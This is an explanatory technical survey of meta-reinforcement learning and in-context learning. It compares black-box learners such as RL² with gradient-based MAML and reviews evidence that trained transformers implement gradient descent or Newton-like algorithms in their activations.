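A bandit problem offers several "arms", each of which pays out with its own unknown probability, and the learner tries to collect as much as it can in a limited number of pulls. Statisticians have studied bandits for decades, so there are strong human-designed methods to compare with. Thompson sampling draws a plausible payout rate for each arm from its current beliefs and pulls the arm with the highest draw. UCB1 favors arms that have done well or that it has rarely tried. The Gittins index is the Bayes-optimal method for an endless problem with discounted rewards. Duan and colleagues tuned the baselines separately for each setting and measured the average total reward:

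| Setting | Random | Thompson sampling | UCB1 | Gittins index | RL² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 arms, 10 pulls | 5.0 | 5.7 | 6.7 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 10 arms, 100 pulls | 49.9 | 76.7 | 82.4 | 82.8 | 83.5 |
| 50 arms, 500 pulls | 249.6 | 427.2 | 457.6 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

RL² matches or slightly beats the classical methods on short problems, partly because those methods were designed for long-run performance. On the longest problem, it does worse than they do. To find out why, Duan and colleagues trained the same network to imitate the Gittins index, and it then performed as well as the index. So the architecture could represent a better procedure, but the outer loop had not found it.

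Random decision problems with ten states and five actions show the same pattern. Over ten episodes, RL² earned a reward of 156.2, compared with 150.2 for the best human-designed method. Over a hundred episodes, it earned 1,913.7, compared with 1,973.9. Duan and colleagues think RL² did well on short trials because ten episodes are too few to estimate how the environment works, and training on the actual trial length taught the network to stop exploring early.

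In the maze experiment, the network received only images and had two attempts at finding a target in each maze. Its successful routes averaged 52.4 steps on the first attempt and 39.1 on the second. In larger mazes than it had trained on, the averages fell from 180.1 to 151.8. When Duan and colleagues let it continue for five attempts, its routes in the small mazes stayed at about 43 steps, so it neither improved further nor got much worse. It sometimes failed to retain the target's location and searched again. These figures come from the best training run, and the results varied greatly with the network's initial weights.

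Wang and colleagues froze a network's weights after training and tested it on two-armed bandits with 100 pulls. It did better than Thompson sampling and UCB but worse than the Gittins index. They also trained networks on bandits with linked arms, where a good left arm implied a bad right arm. These networks did well on linked bandits but worse on independent ones, while networks trained on independent arms did worse on linked bandits. The training tasks had shaped the learned procedure, as the imaginary reading of 2 does in the hidden-number task.

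### What kind of procedure did the outer loop produce?

Wang and colleagues concluded that the learned procedure can be very different from the algorithm that trained it. Their clearest example is a bandit with eleven arms and only five pulls. One of the first ten arms pays 5 and the other nine pay 1. The eleventh pays at most 1, but the amount identifies the arm that pays 5. Pulling it first earns 0.55 on average and allows four payouts of 5, for an average total of 20.55. Trying the other arms until the best one turns up earns 11 on average. The trained network pulled the informative arm once and then switched to the best arm. Thompson sampling searched the arms one at a time, even when given the true range of tasks.

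In another experiment, the payout probabilities drifted quickly in some tasks and slowly in others. Wang and colleagues fitted a standard learning rule to the network's choices. The rule moves its estimate a fixed fraction of the way towards each new reward, and the best-fitting fraction was higher in the fast-changing tasks. The network's weights were frozen, so the change in learning speed must have come from its activations.

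The two-step task comes from neuroscience, where researchers use it to distinguish habit from planning. A player chooses between two actions, each of which can lead to place A or place B. Action 1 leads to A 75% of the time and to B otherwise, and action 2 does the reverse. One place gives a reward with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, and the better place varies from task to task. Suppose the player takes action 2, lands in A by a rare transition and gets a reward. A "model-free" learner, which repeats whatever action came before a reward, would choose action 2 again. A "model-based" learner, which uses its knowledge of where actions lead, would switch to action 1 because it reaches A more often.

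The trained network switched, even though the outer loop used a model-free algorithm. Wang and colleagues warn that this doesn't show the network had learned to plan, because a model-free system can make the same choices if it represents its situation in a suitable way. They suspect that their network worked this way. That seems likely, because the transition probabilities were the same in every task, so the weights could store a rule such as "after a reward in A, take action 1" without any planning.

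Dasgupta, Wang and colleagues (2019) applied the same method to a harder kind of inference in *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning*. In one version of the task, an agent had four steps to set variables in an unknown causal system and watch the effects. It then had to pick the variable with the highest value after an outside intervention. They set the learning rate to zero and tested the agents on 408 causal graphs not used in training. The agents chose informative interventions and drew causal conclusions from the results, although nobody had programmed a causal-inference method into them.

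### Replacing the hidden state with a context

A recurrent network must compress its history into a hidden state of fixed size. A transformer instead keeps a record of earlier inputs, called its context, and uses an operation called attention to take weighted averages over it. This is enough to solve the hidden-number task. Suppose the context holds a start marker with the stored value 2, followed by readings of 3, 4 and 5. An attention unit that gives all four entries equal weight outputs

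$$\tfrac{1}{4}(2 + 3 + 4 + 5) = 3.5.$$

With ten readings it would average eleven entries, so it adjusts to the amount of data without storing a count. Trained transformers can also run more complex procedures, including some that resemble gradient descent.

The two architectures are closely related. In "linear" attention, a simplified form, the network can keep a running sum of values and divide it by a running total of weights. When every entry has equal weight, this is the count-and-sum solution. *MATE* (Hwang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) builds a whole memory this way. Its network turns each step of experience into a list of numbers and adds the lists up. If a task stays the same, the order of the evidence doesn't affect what a Bayesian should believe, so a sum can hold everything relevant. MATE performed about as well as a transformer and an LSTM on simulated locomotion tasks, and better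 on robot manipulation tasks. A plain sum would suit Wang and colleagues' drifting bandits less well, because recent rewards matter more there.

DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team took the black-box approach to a much larger scale in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023). Their agent, AdA, acts in a simulated 3D world with more than $10^{40}$ possible tasks. Many tasks have hidden rules, such as which two objects combine to make a third, and the agent has to find them by experiment. Each attempt lasts between 10 and 40 seconds. As in RL², AdA's memory persists across attempts at one task and its weights stay fixed at test time. (The team calls one attempt a "trial" and the whole series an "episode", the reverse of Duan and colleagues' usage.)

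AdA's score improved with more attempts on over 80% of 1,000 unseen tasks. It continued to improve up to 13 attempts, although no training series had more than six. On 30 hand-designed tasks, AdA improved at least as quickly as human players over the first few attempts, though some players experienced lag. AdA failed at a task that the human players could solve. The task required using one object to move another, a situation that is extremely rare in AdA's training world.

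AdA's ability to adapt depended heavily on its form of memory. A plain recurrent network of the same total size adapted poorly, but adding attention over its past activations recovered most of the transformer's performance. Larger models and longer memories also helped, especially when the agent had more attempts. The choice of training tasks mattered just as much. AdA did far better when an automatic curriculum selected tasks near the limit of its ability than when it trained on randomly chosen tasks.

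### Black-box learners in 2025 and 2026

Attention takes a lot of computation over long histories, so several recent projects return to compact memories. In *Remember Less, Adapt Longer* (2026), agents with various kinds of memory repeatedly attempted a task that required finding a key and then a door. Their success rate rose from about 0.15 on the first attempt to above 0.8 on the ninth. An agent without the long-term memory stayed near its first-attempt rate.

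The agent in *METTA* (Najar, Hasani and colleagues, 2026) receives the same inputs as RL² but updates its memory with a hand-written gradient step, so it combines the two kinds of inner loop. It succeeded more than half the time on families of robot tasks absent from training, well ahead of RL². Najar and colleagues credit the more active memory, but their agent can also look back at summaries of earlier episodes, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the gradient step. When they switched off the memory updates, performance dropped sharply in mazes where the agent had to search for the goal, but barely changed on a set of robot tasks where it could observe the goal directly.

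The most active new area is language-model agents. Large language models can learn a task from examples in the prompt, but they are not automatically good at trial and error. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) notes that even frontier models often explore erratically on bandit problems without targeted training. It reports that training across episodes produced large improvements that carried over to unseen tasks.

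LaMer, the method in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025), applies RL²'s whole-trial objective to language agents. It credits each action with the later reward in the same episode, plus a discounted share of the reward from later episodes. *MAGE* (2026) uses only the reward from the final episode. In both methods, the agent writes reflections on its past attempts and adds them to its context. Part of the state that adapts is therefore text a person can read, unlike RL²'s hidden state.

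An agent can also adapt through its context and its weights at the same time. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) compared ways of adapting on streams of related tasks. On average across its benchmarks, learning in context gave the largest gain of any single method. The best results came from combining it with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that updates the weights. In this combination, learning in context is the learned inner loop and GRPO is the hand-designed one.

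## Does a fixed update rule limit what can be learned?

In principle, deep networks trained with MAML can learn nearly as much as black-box learners, even though MAML uses the same update rule for every task and the outer loop can give a black-box learner almost any rule. Finn and Levine (2017) proved in *Meta-Learning and Universality* that a single gradient step from suitable starting weights can approximate any learning procedure that ignores the order of its examples. The fixed rule matters more when a new task is unlike the training tasks and has plenty of data.

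### The universality theorem

Finn and Levine treat a learning procedure as a function $F(S, x^*)$ that takes support data $S$ and a new input $x^*$ and returns a prediction. A large enough recurrent network can approximate any such function, because it receives both $S$ and $x^*$ as inputs. It is less obvious that MAML can, because the labels in $S$ affect its prediction only through the gradient.

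The theorem is that for any continuous $F$ and any desired accuracy, some deep network with ReLU units has starting weights $\theta$ for which

$$f\big(x^*;\; \theta - \alpha \nabla L_S(\theta)\big) \approx F(S, x^*)$$

whenever the inputs and labels stay within a bounded range. It has several conditions:

- The network must be deep enough for the function in question.
- The step size $\alpha$ can't be zero. The derivation also treats it as small and drops terms in $\alpha^2$.
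- $F$ can't depend on the order of the support examples, since the gradient averages over them.
- The gradient of the loss must reveal the label.
- If the labels are continuous and the loss is squared error, no two support examples may share an input.

A network that outputs 0 before the inner step illustrates the condition on the loss. If the loss is half the squared error, the gradient with respect to the output is $0 - y = -y$, which determines the label $y$. With absolute error, the gradient is $-1$ for every positive label, so labels of 3 and 300 have the same effect. Among classification losses, cross-entropy, the usual choice, meets the condition, but hinge loss fails it for the same reason as absolute error.

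The hidden-number task does not meet the last condition, because its readings come with no inputs to tell them apart. The squared-error gradient therefore depends only on their average. The average is enough for the best estimate from three readings, but three readings that average 4 produce the same gradient as ten readings with that average. No choice of starting weights, depth or number of steps would let MAML take the number of readings into account. Numbering the readings and giving the model each reading's number as an input would satisfy the condition.

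### How the gradient carries the labels

Finn and Levine prove the theorem by building a suitable network. It has some layers that extract features, a long chain of linear layers and a final block that produces the output. With one support example $(x, y)$, it works like this:

1. Before the inner step, the network outputs zero for every input, so the error signal that travels backwards through it is a linear function of $y$.
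2. The gradient for each linear layer multiplies this backward signal by the forward activations, which contain features of $x$. The step therefore writes information about both $x$ and $y$ into the weights. Each layer can store only a little, which is why the chain is long.
3. When the new input $x^*$ arrives, the altered layers produce
$$z = -\alpha \sum_i A_i\, e(y)\, k_i(x, x^*),$$
where $e(y)$ is the backward signal. Finn and Levine divide the range of inputs into small cells and assign one layer to each pair of cells. The factor $k_i$ is 1 if $x$ and $x^*$ fall in that layer's pair of cells and 0 otherwise, and the matrix $A_i$ selects a copy of $y$ in a slot reserved for that pair. The result is a long list that is zero except for $y$ in one slot, and the slot's position records where $x$ and $x^*$ lie.
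4. The final block turns this list into whatever $F$ requires. It can do so because an ordinary network can approximate any continuous function of its input.

The network also needs a way to treat support inputs and new inputs differently. One extra weight starts at zero and changes during the inner step, so the later computation can depend on whether the step has happened. With several support examples, their contributions to $z$ add up, so $z$ gives how often each kind of example occurred.

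In this construction the gradient step mainly copies the data into the weights, and the final block does the learning. The step doesn't have to improve the fit to the support data, and Finn and Levine point out that the construction works even when the gradient points in the wrong direction. A small enough gradient step normally lowers the loss, but here the output switches abruptly once the weights move, so a step of this size isn't guaranteed to lower it.

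With 100 cells for each of the two inputs, the network in the proof would need about 10,000 linear layers, which is far from practical. Finn and Levine call the design simple but inefficient, and they expect much simpler networks to be enough when the loss and data are sensible.

One experiment tested whether depth matters in practice by having MAML infer a cubic polynomial from 40 points with one gradient step. All the networks had about 40,000 weights, in one to five hidden layers. MAML did clearly better with more layers. Networks that received the polynomial's coefficients directly gained nothing from a second hidden layer, so the extra depth helped with learning the polynomial rather than representing it.

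The theorem shows that suitable weights exist, but not that the outer loop will find them. *Learning to Learn with Gradients* (Finn, 2018) describes expressive power as necessary but not sufficient for learning a procedure. Black-box learners have the same problem, as RL²'s shortfall on the longest bandit task showed.

### Why behavior doesn't identify the inner loop

Both kinds of learner can approximate the same procedures, so support data and predictions alone may not be enough to tell them apart. The count-and-sum network matched MAML's answer without computing a gradient, and a system that does take a gradient step might behave like a nearest-neighbor lookup or a Bayesian calculation.

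A system's behavior can rule out some update rules. If its answers change when the support examples are reordered, it can't be taking one step on their average loss, though it could be taking a separate step on each example. Learning more requires looking inside the system or testing it under conditions its training didn't cover.

### What gradient descent guarantees

Suppose all three readings in a hidden-number task average 20, far from the usual 2. One MAML step of size 0.75 gives $2 + 0.75 \times 18 = 15.5$. The count-and-sum network gives $(2+60)/4 = 15.5$ as well, and so does the shortcut that always divides by 4. They separate when more readings arrive, here with the average staying at 20:

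| Learner | 3 readings | 10 readings | 100 readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, one step | 15.5 | 15.5 | 15.5 |
| Gradient descent, ten steps | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| Count and sum, $(2+s)/(1+n)$ | 15.5 | 18.4 | 19.8 |
| Shortcut, $(2+s)/4$ | 15.5 | 50.5 | 500.5 |

Finn calls a learning algorithm consistent if its predictions approach the true answers as data grows without limit. Gradient descent run for enough steps is consistent here because its guess approaches the average reading from any starting point, and that average approaches the hidden number. The count-and-sum network is also consistent, but only because of the particular rule it contains. Training on three readings alone wouldn't rule out the shortcut, which gets worse with more data.

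The main argument for a hand-designed update rule is that more gradient steps on more data can overcome any initialization the outer loop chooses. A black-box learner has no such guarantee, because its weights are fixed and were trained only on the meta-training tasks. On a very different task, its hidden state may not encode the information the task requires, or the fixed weights may not use that state correctly, however much data the learner receives.

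The guarantee covers only the inner loss that a person wrote, which may not match the outer objective. It also requires enough steps, as the first row of the table shows. On familiar tasks those steps make the guess less accurate, moving it from 3.5 to 4 in the original example, so somebody has to decide when to keep going.

Deep networks also have nonconvex losses, so gradient descent may stop at a local minimum, and the learned starting point influences which one. Finn acknowledges that nobody can prove gradient descent consistent in general. Support for its consistency comes from convex problems and from evidence that large networks usually reach a low training loss. She therefore asks only that a learned procedure be as consistent as gradient descent. The network must also be able to represent the right answer with the weights that adapt. A version such as ANIL, which adapts only the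 final layer, can't learn a task that needs new features.

The guarantee is even weaker in reinforcement learning. *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a revised version of Beck and colleagues' survey, notes that MAML's inner loop inherits the guarantees of REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, which leads to a locally optimal policy, but calls these guarantees rather weak. Because the gradient is only an estimate, a single step can make the policy worse. A good estimate usually takes many episodes, so this kind of inner loop is poorly suited to tasks that allow only a few.

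### Testing the guarantee

Finn and Levine tested what happens when MAML takes more inner steps than it was trained with. They trained it with five steps on sine waves, then let it take more on new waves, using the same five points from each wave at every step. It kept improving, especially on waves outside the training range. On a task with 20 handwritten characters and one example of each, it took 100 steps with no drop in test accuracy. A randomly initialized network fitted the 20 examples perfectly but did very badly on new ones. Extra steps hurt in the hidden-number task but not here, presumably because the learned start led to solutions that generalize.

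They also compared MAML with two black-box learners that matched it on familiar tasks. Training had covered sine waves with heights up to 5, and the test used heights from 5 to 10 and new phases. MAML did better on these waves and on stretched and slanted characters. This fits the argument for gradient descent, but it is mostly evidence about learning from a few examples, while consistency is a claim about learning from a lot of data.

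A more direct test comes from Xiong, Zintgraf and colleagues (2021), in *On the Practical Consistency of Meta-Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*. They trained agents on one family of tasks and let them adapt to a task from another. They then scored each agent against an identical one trained from scratch on the new task:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{reward after adapting} - \text{reward of an untrained agent}}{\text{reward after training from scratch} - \text{reward of an untrained agent}}.$$

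Xiong and colleagues tested MAML, RL² and VariBAD, which trains one network to infer the task and another to act on that inference. They tested RL² and VariBAD with fixed weights, as is usual, and also with gradient descent updating all the weights on the new task. A score of 1 means that the agent did as well as one trained from scratch, and 0 means that it did no better than an untrained one.

In the navigation tasks, an agent starts at the center of a circle and looks for a goal on the edge. Training covered goals in one quarter of the circle, and the test used another quarter. The sparse version gives a reward only near the goal. Other tests changed the simulated cheetah's target speed, switched it from matching a speed to running as far as possible, or swapped the cheetah for the ant. The average scores were:

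| Agent | Navigation | Sparse navigation | Cheetah, new speed | Cheetah, speed to distance | Cheetah to ant or reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| RL², fixed weights | −0.49 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.00 |
| RL², updated weights | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.39 |
| VariBAD, fixed weights | −0.20 | 0.03 | −0.05 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| VariBAD, updated weights | 0.91 | 0.29 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.66 |

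With fixed weights, the black-box learners barely adapted, and on ordinary navigation they did worse than untrained agents. MAML came close to training from scratch on four of the five tests. The comparison is uneven, though, because the fixed-weight agents adapted over a few episodes, while the gradient-based ones had two to ten million time steps. The results show that these black-box learners didn't adapt in the way they were built to, but not how one trained for much longer trials would do.

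The guarantee can fail in navigation tasks with sparse rewards. MAML's learned initialization sent the agent towards its training goals, where there was no longer any reward. Because every episode's reward was zero, the policy gradient was also zero. The weights therefore never changed, and more such episodes would not have helped.

The black-box agents did somewhat better on this test once gradient descent updated their weights. VariBAD, trained on goals to the left, at first went left every time. Updates to its other components, such as the network that predicts how the environment behaves, then changed its behavior largely at random. As a result, it sometimes moved toward the goal, though more by luck than by a strategy for exploring. It still did much worse than an agent trained from scratch.

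Updating the weights helped on every test, so a designer can give a learned inner loop the guarantee by adding gradient descent on top of it. Xiong and colleagues also tried continuing the outer loop on many tasks from the new family. RL² then scored 0.98 on new cheetah speeds and 0.71 on sparse navigation, while MAML scored 0.80 and −0.02. Updating the weights all the time slightly reduced performance on some familiar tasks, but updating only on unfamiliar tasks is difficult because the agent has to recognize them.

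Another approach puts a consistent procedure inside the black-box learner. *RL³* (Bhatia, Nashed and Zilberstein, 2023) gives an RL² agent an extra input from a hand-written reinforcement-learning routine. The routine estimates the long-run reward of each action in the current task and counts how often the agent has tried it. These estimates approach the true values if the agent tries every action often enough in every situation. The agent can rely on its learned shortcuts early in a task and on the estimates later. In simple bandit problems where each pull either gives a reward or doesn't, the estimates and counts contain everything a Bayes-optimal player needs, much as the count and sum do in the hidden-number task.

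RL³ earned more reward than RL² over long trials and adapted better to unfamiliar tasks, even though the RL² baseline used a transformer instead of the original recurrent network. The experiments covered only problems with discrete states and actions. The mathematical guarantee applies only to the estimates, not to the agent's choices, because the outer loop still determines how the network uses the estimates.

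## What algorithms have been found in the activations of trained networks?

Researchers have found that the activations of small transformers trained on regression problems closely match gradient descent. The clearest case is a network with a single simplified attention layer, whose trained weights carry out one gradient step on the examples in its context. Deeper networks use a faster method than plain gradient descent. It is still unclear which algorithm large language models use to learn from examples in a prompt, or whether they use a single algorithm at all.

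Some of this evidence consists of constructions, which are weights worked out by hand to make a network run a certain algorithm. Like the universality theorem, a construction shows only that suitable weights exist. Other studies compare a trained network's predictions with an algorithm's, but a different algorithm might match the network's predictions equally well. The most direct evidence comes from inspecting trained weights, but it exists mainly for the smallest networks.

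### One attention layer as one gradient step

An attention layer multiplies each entry in the context by three trained matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It then adds to each entry a weighted sum of the values, where the weights depend on how well the entry's query matches each key. Standard attention uses a function called softmax to make the weights positive and add up to 1. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023) leave softmax out. The weight is then just the dot product of key and query:

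$$e_j \leftarrow e_j + P \sum_{i=1}^{N} v_i\,(k_i^\top q_j).$$

Here $e_j$ is an entry, $q_j$ is its query, $k_i$ and $v_i$ are the keys and values of the $N$ examples, and $P$ is a fourth trained matrix.

Now take a linear model that predicts $Wx$ for an input $x$, with the squared error over the $N$ examples as its loss:

$$L(W) = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \|W x_i - y_i\|^2.$$

One gradient step of size $\eta$ from a starting matrix $W_0$ changes $W$ by

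$$\Delta W = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (y_i - W_0 x_i)\,x_i^\top,$$

so it changes the prediction for a new input $x^*$ by

$$\Delta W x^* = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (y_i - W_0 x_i)\,(x_i^\top x^*).$$

This has the same form as linear attention. Each example contributes its current error, weighted by the dot product of its input with the new one. If each entry holds an input and its label, $e_i = (x_i, y_i)$, the layer needs only the following weights:

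- The key and query matrices pick out the input part of an entry.
- The value matrix computes the negative error, $W_0 x_i - y_i$.
- $P$ multiplies the result by $\eta/N$.

The entry for the new input starts with $-W_0 x^*$ in its label slot. The update changes this to $-(W_0 + \Delta W)x^*$, and reversing the sign gives the prediction.

Suppose the context has two examples, an input of 1 with label 2 and an input of 2 with label 4, and the new input is 3. Start from $W_0 = 0$ with $\eta = 0.2$. The gradient is $\tfrac12(-2 \times 1 - 4 \times 2) = -5$, so gradient descent moves the weight to 1 and predicts 3. The attention layer gets the same answer without computing a weight:

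$$\frac{0.2}{2}\,\big[\,2 \times (1 \times 3) + 4 \times (2 \times 3)\,\big] = 0.1 \times 30 = 3.$$

The layer also replaces the two labels with the errors that remain after the step, $2 - 1 = 1$ and $4 - 2 = 2$. A second identical layer therefore adds $0.1 \times (1 \times 3 + 2 \times 6) = 1.5$ and raises the prediction to 4.5, exactly as a second gradient step would. Each further layer halves the remaining distance to the true answer, 6.

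The layer can also solve the hidden-number task. Suppose every reading has an input of 1, $W_0 = 2$ and $\eta = 0.75$. Readings of 3, 4 and 5 differ from 2 by 1, 2 and 3. The layer multiplies each difference by $0.75/3 = 0.25$ and adds the results to 2, so it outputs $2 + 0.25 \times 6 = 3.5$. This is MAML's inner step, computed in activations. But the factor $\eta/N$ is part of the weights, so it is correct for only one context length. Given ten readings that average 4, the same layer outputs $2 + 0.25 \times 20 = 7$, while MAML's step would give $2 + 0.75 \times 2 = 3.5$.

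### Do trained networks find these weights?

Von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on many small regression tasks to test whether training leads to the construction. Each task had its own random linear rule, ten noise-free examples with ten-dimensional inputs, and one new input whose output the layer had to predict. They then compared the trained layer with the construction, which took one gradient step with the best step size they could find.

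On 10,000 fresh tasks, the trained layer and gradient descent made almost identical predictions. Their predictions also responded almost identically to changes in the new input, so they had inferred nearly the same linear rule. They still matched on larger inputs and steeper rules than in training, losing accuracy at the same rate. When the researchers scaled down the trained layer's updates and applied it up to 50 times in a row, its loss fell just as it did with repeated gradient steps.

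The trained weights also matched the constructed ones. After a correction for scale, the two sets looked alike, and averaging them gave a layer with the same loss. The close match makes sense, because one gradient step is the best a single linear attention layer can do on such problems, as *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proves.

Networks with more layers did better than the same number of plain gradient steps. Von Oswald and colleagues could describe them with a variant called GD++, which also transforms the inputs at each step:

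$$x_j \leftarrow (I - \gamma X X^\top)\,x_j,$$

where the columns of $X$ are the example inputs. The transformation shrinks the directions in which the inputs vary most, so that one step size suits all directions better. A network that applied one trained layer twice matched GD++ in both predictions and weights. A network with five separately trained layers matched its predictions, but only after the researchers had tuned a step size and a $\gamma$ for each layer. Averaging its weights with the constructed ones raised the loss, so the case for GD++ in this network is mostly behavioral.

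Restoring softmax weakened the match with gradient descent. A single softmax layer with one head (one set of attention matrices) could not reproduce a gradient step. A layer with two heads came much closer because the heads' unwanted terms largely canceled, which was visible in the trained weights. The network still had trouble reaching a loss as low as gradient descent's.

The linear model can also take learned features as input. The researchers put an ordinary network layer before the attention layer and trained both together on sine waves. The result closely resembled a network meta-trained to take one gradient step on its output layer, a design much like ANIL's.

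### Looped transformers

A looped transformer applies the same layers repeatedly with the same weights, so each pass can serve as one iteration of an algorithm. This makes it easier to prove what training should produce. In *Can Looped Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent for In-Context Learning?*, Gatmiry, Saunshi and colleagues (2024) study a linear attention layer applied $L$ times to noise-free regression examples. They prove that the weights with the lowest average loss carry out $L$ steps of preconditioned gradient descent:

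$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \tfrac{1}{n} A\, \nabla \ell(w_t), \qquad A \approx (\Sigma^{*})^{-1}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of examples, $\ell$ is the squared error with its constant factor absorbed, and $\Sigma^*$ is the covariance of the inputs across the training distribution. The ideal preconditioner would use the covariance of the examples in the current context, but the trained layer has one fixed matrix $A$ for all tasks, so it does best with one that suits a typical task.

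The theorem assumes that the inputs are normally distributed and that most entries of the attention matrices are fixed at values that suit gradient descent. It also requires $8Ld^2/\sqrt{n} \le 2^{-2L}$ for $L$ loops, $d$-dimensional inputs and $n$ examples per task, so two loops and ten dimensions need more than 650 million examples. Gatmiry and colleagues also prove that training converges close to the best weights, but only when $\Sigma^*$ is the identity matrix and one group of weights starts at zero. Their synthetic experiments support the theory, so the condition on $n$ probably reflects the proof technique more than the networks.

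The preconditioner depends on the task distribution, as the starting value of 2 does in the hidden-number task. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), an overview of deep-learning theory, describes the same dependence across research on in-context regression.

### Learning to predict the next observation

All these networks were trained on regression tasks, so their outer objective explicitly rewarded learning from examples. Language models are instead trained to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word. In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) moved closer to this setting by training transformers to predict the next observation at each step in a sequence of vectors.

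In the simplest sequences, a matrix $W^*$ turns each observation into the next, with some noise:

$$s_{t+1} = W^* s_t + \text{noise}.$$

Every sequence has a new random $W^*$, which the network has to infer from the observations so far. In a harder version the network sees only part of the system's state, and in another the rule is nonlinear. The researchers proposed that the network fits its own matrix $\Phi$ by lowering

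$$L_t(\Phi) = \sum_{t'=1}^{t-1} \tfrac12 \,\|s_{t'+1} - \Phi s_{t'}\|^2.$$

They call this the mesa-objective, though whether such networks count as mesa-optimizers is a separate question.

In the proposed process, an early layer copies the previous observation into the current entry, which turns the sequence into pairs of inputs and labels. Later layers then fit $\Phi$ to these pairs.

To test for the copying stage, the researchers trained linear probes, simple models that estimate a quantity from a network's activations. After training, a probe could recover the previous observation almost perfectly from the first layer's output, but could not recover earlier observations. When the network received only part of the state, probes could recover the previous four observations. This fits the theory, since a single partial observation is not enough to predict the next one.

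For the fitting stage, the strongest evidence again comes from linear attention. A single layer, given ready-made pairs, closely matched one gradient step from a learned starting matrix. The researchers describe this as MAML running in context. In a six-layer network, the trained weights were so regular that 16 numbers per attention head could replace the original 3,200 with almost no effect on the loss. But the compressed formula was hard to interpret as an optimizer, so inspecting the weights didn't show what the deeper network was doing.

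The researchers therefore probed each layer for two quantities. One was the next observation, and the other was the current observation after the rescaling

$$\big(S_{t-1}S_{t-1}^\top + \tfrac{1}{\lambda} I\big)^{-1} s_t,$$

where the columns of $S_{t-1}$ are the earlier observations and $\lambda$ controls how strongly the fit favors small matrices. With this rescaling, one gradient step is enough to reach the best fit. Both quantities became easier to recover in deeper layers and with longer contexts. The rescaled observation is the more telling of the two, because many prediction methods would bring activations closer to the next observation. Even so, a probe shows only that the information is present, and later layers may not use it.

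The findings largely carried over to standard transformers with softmax. With longer contexts, the error of a seven-layer network fell almost exactly as much as the error of seven steps of the proposed algorithm. This match is more convincing because the researchers had tuned the algorithm for accuracy, not for similarity to the network. They then replaced softmax layers, one at a time, with linear layers trained to imitate them. When the observations had enough dimensions, this made little difference except in the first layer, where copying depends on softmax.

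These results count against induction heads as an alternative explanation. Induction heads are attention circuits that find similar earlier observations and predict whatever followed them. This lookup needs softmax to pick out the closest matches, and it becomes less accurate as the number of dimensions grows.

The theory also explains why the trained networks' error rose briefly before it fell when they learned from ordinary regression examples, as sometimes happens with large language models. Copying pairs every entry with the next one, so it also pairs each label with the unrelated input that follows. A set of $n$ examples therefore produces $n-1$ false pairs. Ordinary least squares fitted to the same overlapping pairs had a similar early rise, and adding a trained separator between examples greatly improved the networks' accuracy.

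*On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) supports part of this account with a mathematical proof. If the data distribution meets a certain condition, a one-layer linear network trained to predict the next observation learns to perform a single step of gradient descent.

### Algorithms that fit as well or better

Deep transformers may be closer to Newton's method than to gradient descent. In the two-example problem, the exact weight is the sum of $xy$ divided by the sum of $x^2$, or $10/5 = 2$. Iterative Newton finds it by improving a guess $m$ for $1/5$, using only multiplication and subtraction:

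$$m_{\text{new}} = 2m - 5m^2.$$

Starting from $m = 0.1$, which corresponds to a weight of 1, three Newton iterations give weights of 1.5, 1.875 and 1.992, because each iteration squares the relative error. Three gradient steps of the earlier size give 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875, since each step only halves the error.

In *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023) trained a 12-layer transformer on problems with 20-dimensional inputs and up to 40 examples. They got a prediction from each layer by retraining only the final readout for that layer. From layer 3 to layer 9, each layer improved the prediction by about as much as three Newton iterations. Some layers made as much progress as hundreds of gradient steps.

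The contrast was larger when the inputs' variance was 100 times greater in half of the directions than in the rest. Gradient descent then needs a step small enough for the high-variance directions, which makes it slow in the low-variance ones. Gradient descent took about 2,000 steps to converge, while the transformer still performed like 21 iterations of Newton's method.

Fu and colleagues also give a construction that runs $k$ Newton iterations in $k+8$ layers. The trained network made faster progress per layer, so it probably did not use that construction. They don't claim that the network runs Newton's iteration exactly, since BFGS, another method that uses curvature, showed a similar trend. They also cite a later finding that a variant of gradient descent can imitate Newton's method and reach the same speed, which further complicates the contrast. GD++ uses curvature too, because the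 matrix $XX^\top$ determines the Hessian of the squared error. Both groups' results therefore suggest that deep transformers correct for curvature, and much of the remaining disagreement is about what to call the algorithm.

The architecture also affects which algorithm a network learns. Fu and colleagues trained an LSTM on the same problems, and it was less accurate than the transformer and fitted recent examples better than earlier ones. It behaved more like gradient descent on one example at a time, perhaps because it can't access the whole context at once.

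Some networks may not iterate at all. In *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task*, Hagiwara (2026) constructs a two-layer transformer that calculates the least-squares line directly:

$$\hat{y}(x^*) = \bar{y} + \frac{C}{V}(x^* - \bar{x}).$$

Here $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ are the averages of the inputs and labels, $C$ is their covariance and $V$ is the variance of the inputs. In the two-example problem, the formula gives $3 + (0.5/0.25) \times 1.5 = 6$ in one pass. The first layer subtracts the averages, and the second computes $C$ and $V$. Attention can't divide, so the division is left to layer normalization, a standard component that rescales each entry by its standard deviation. If $V$ is much larger than the entry's other values, the rescaling divides $C$ by $V$.

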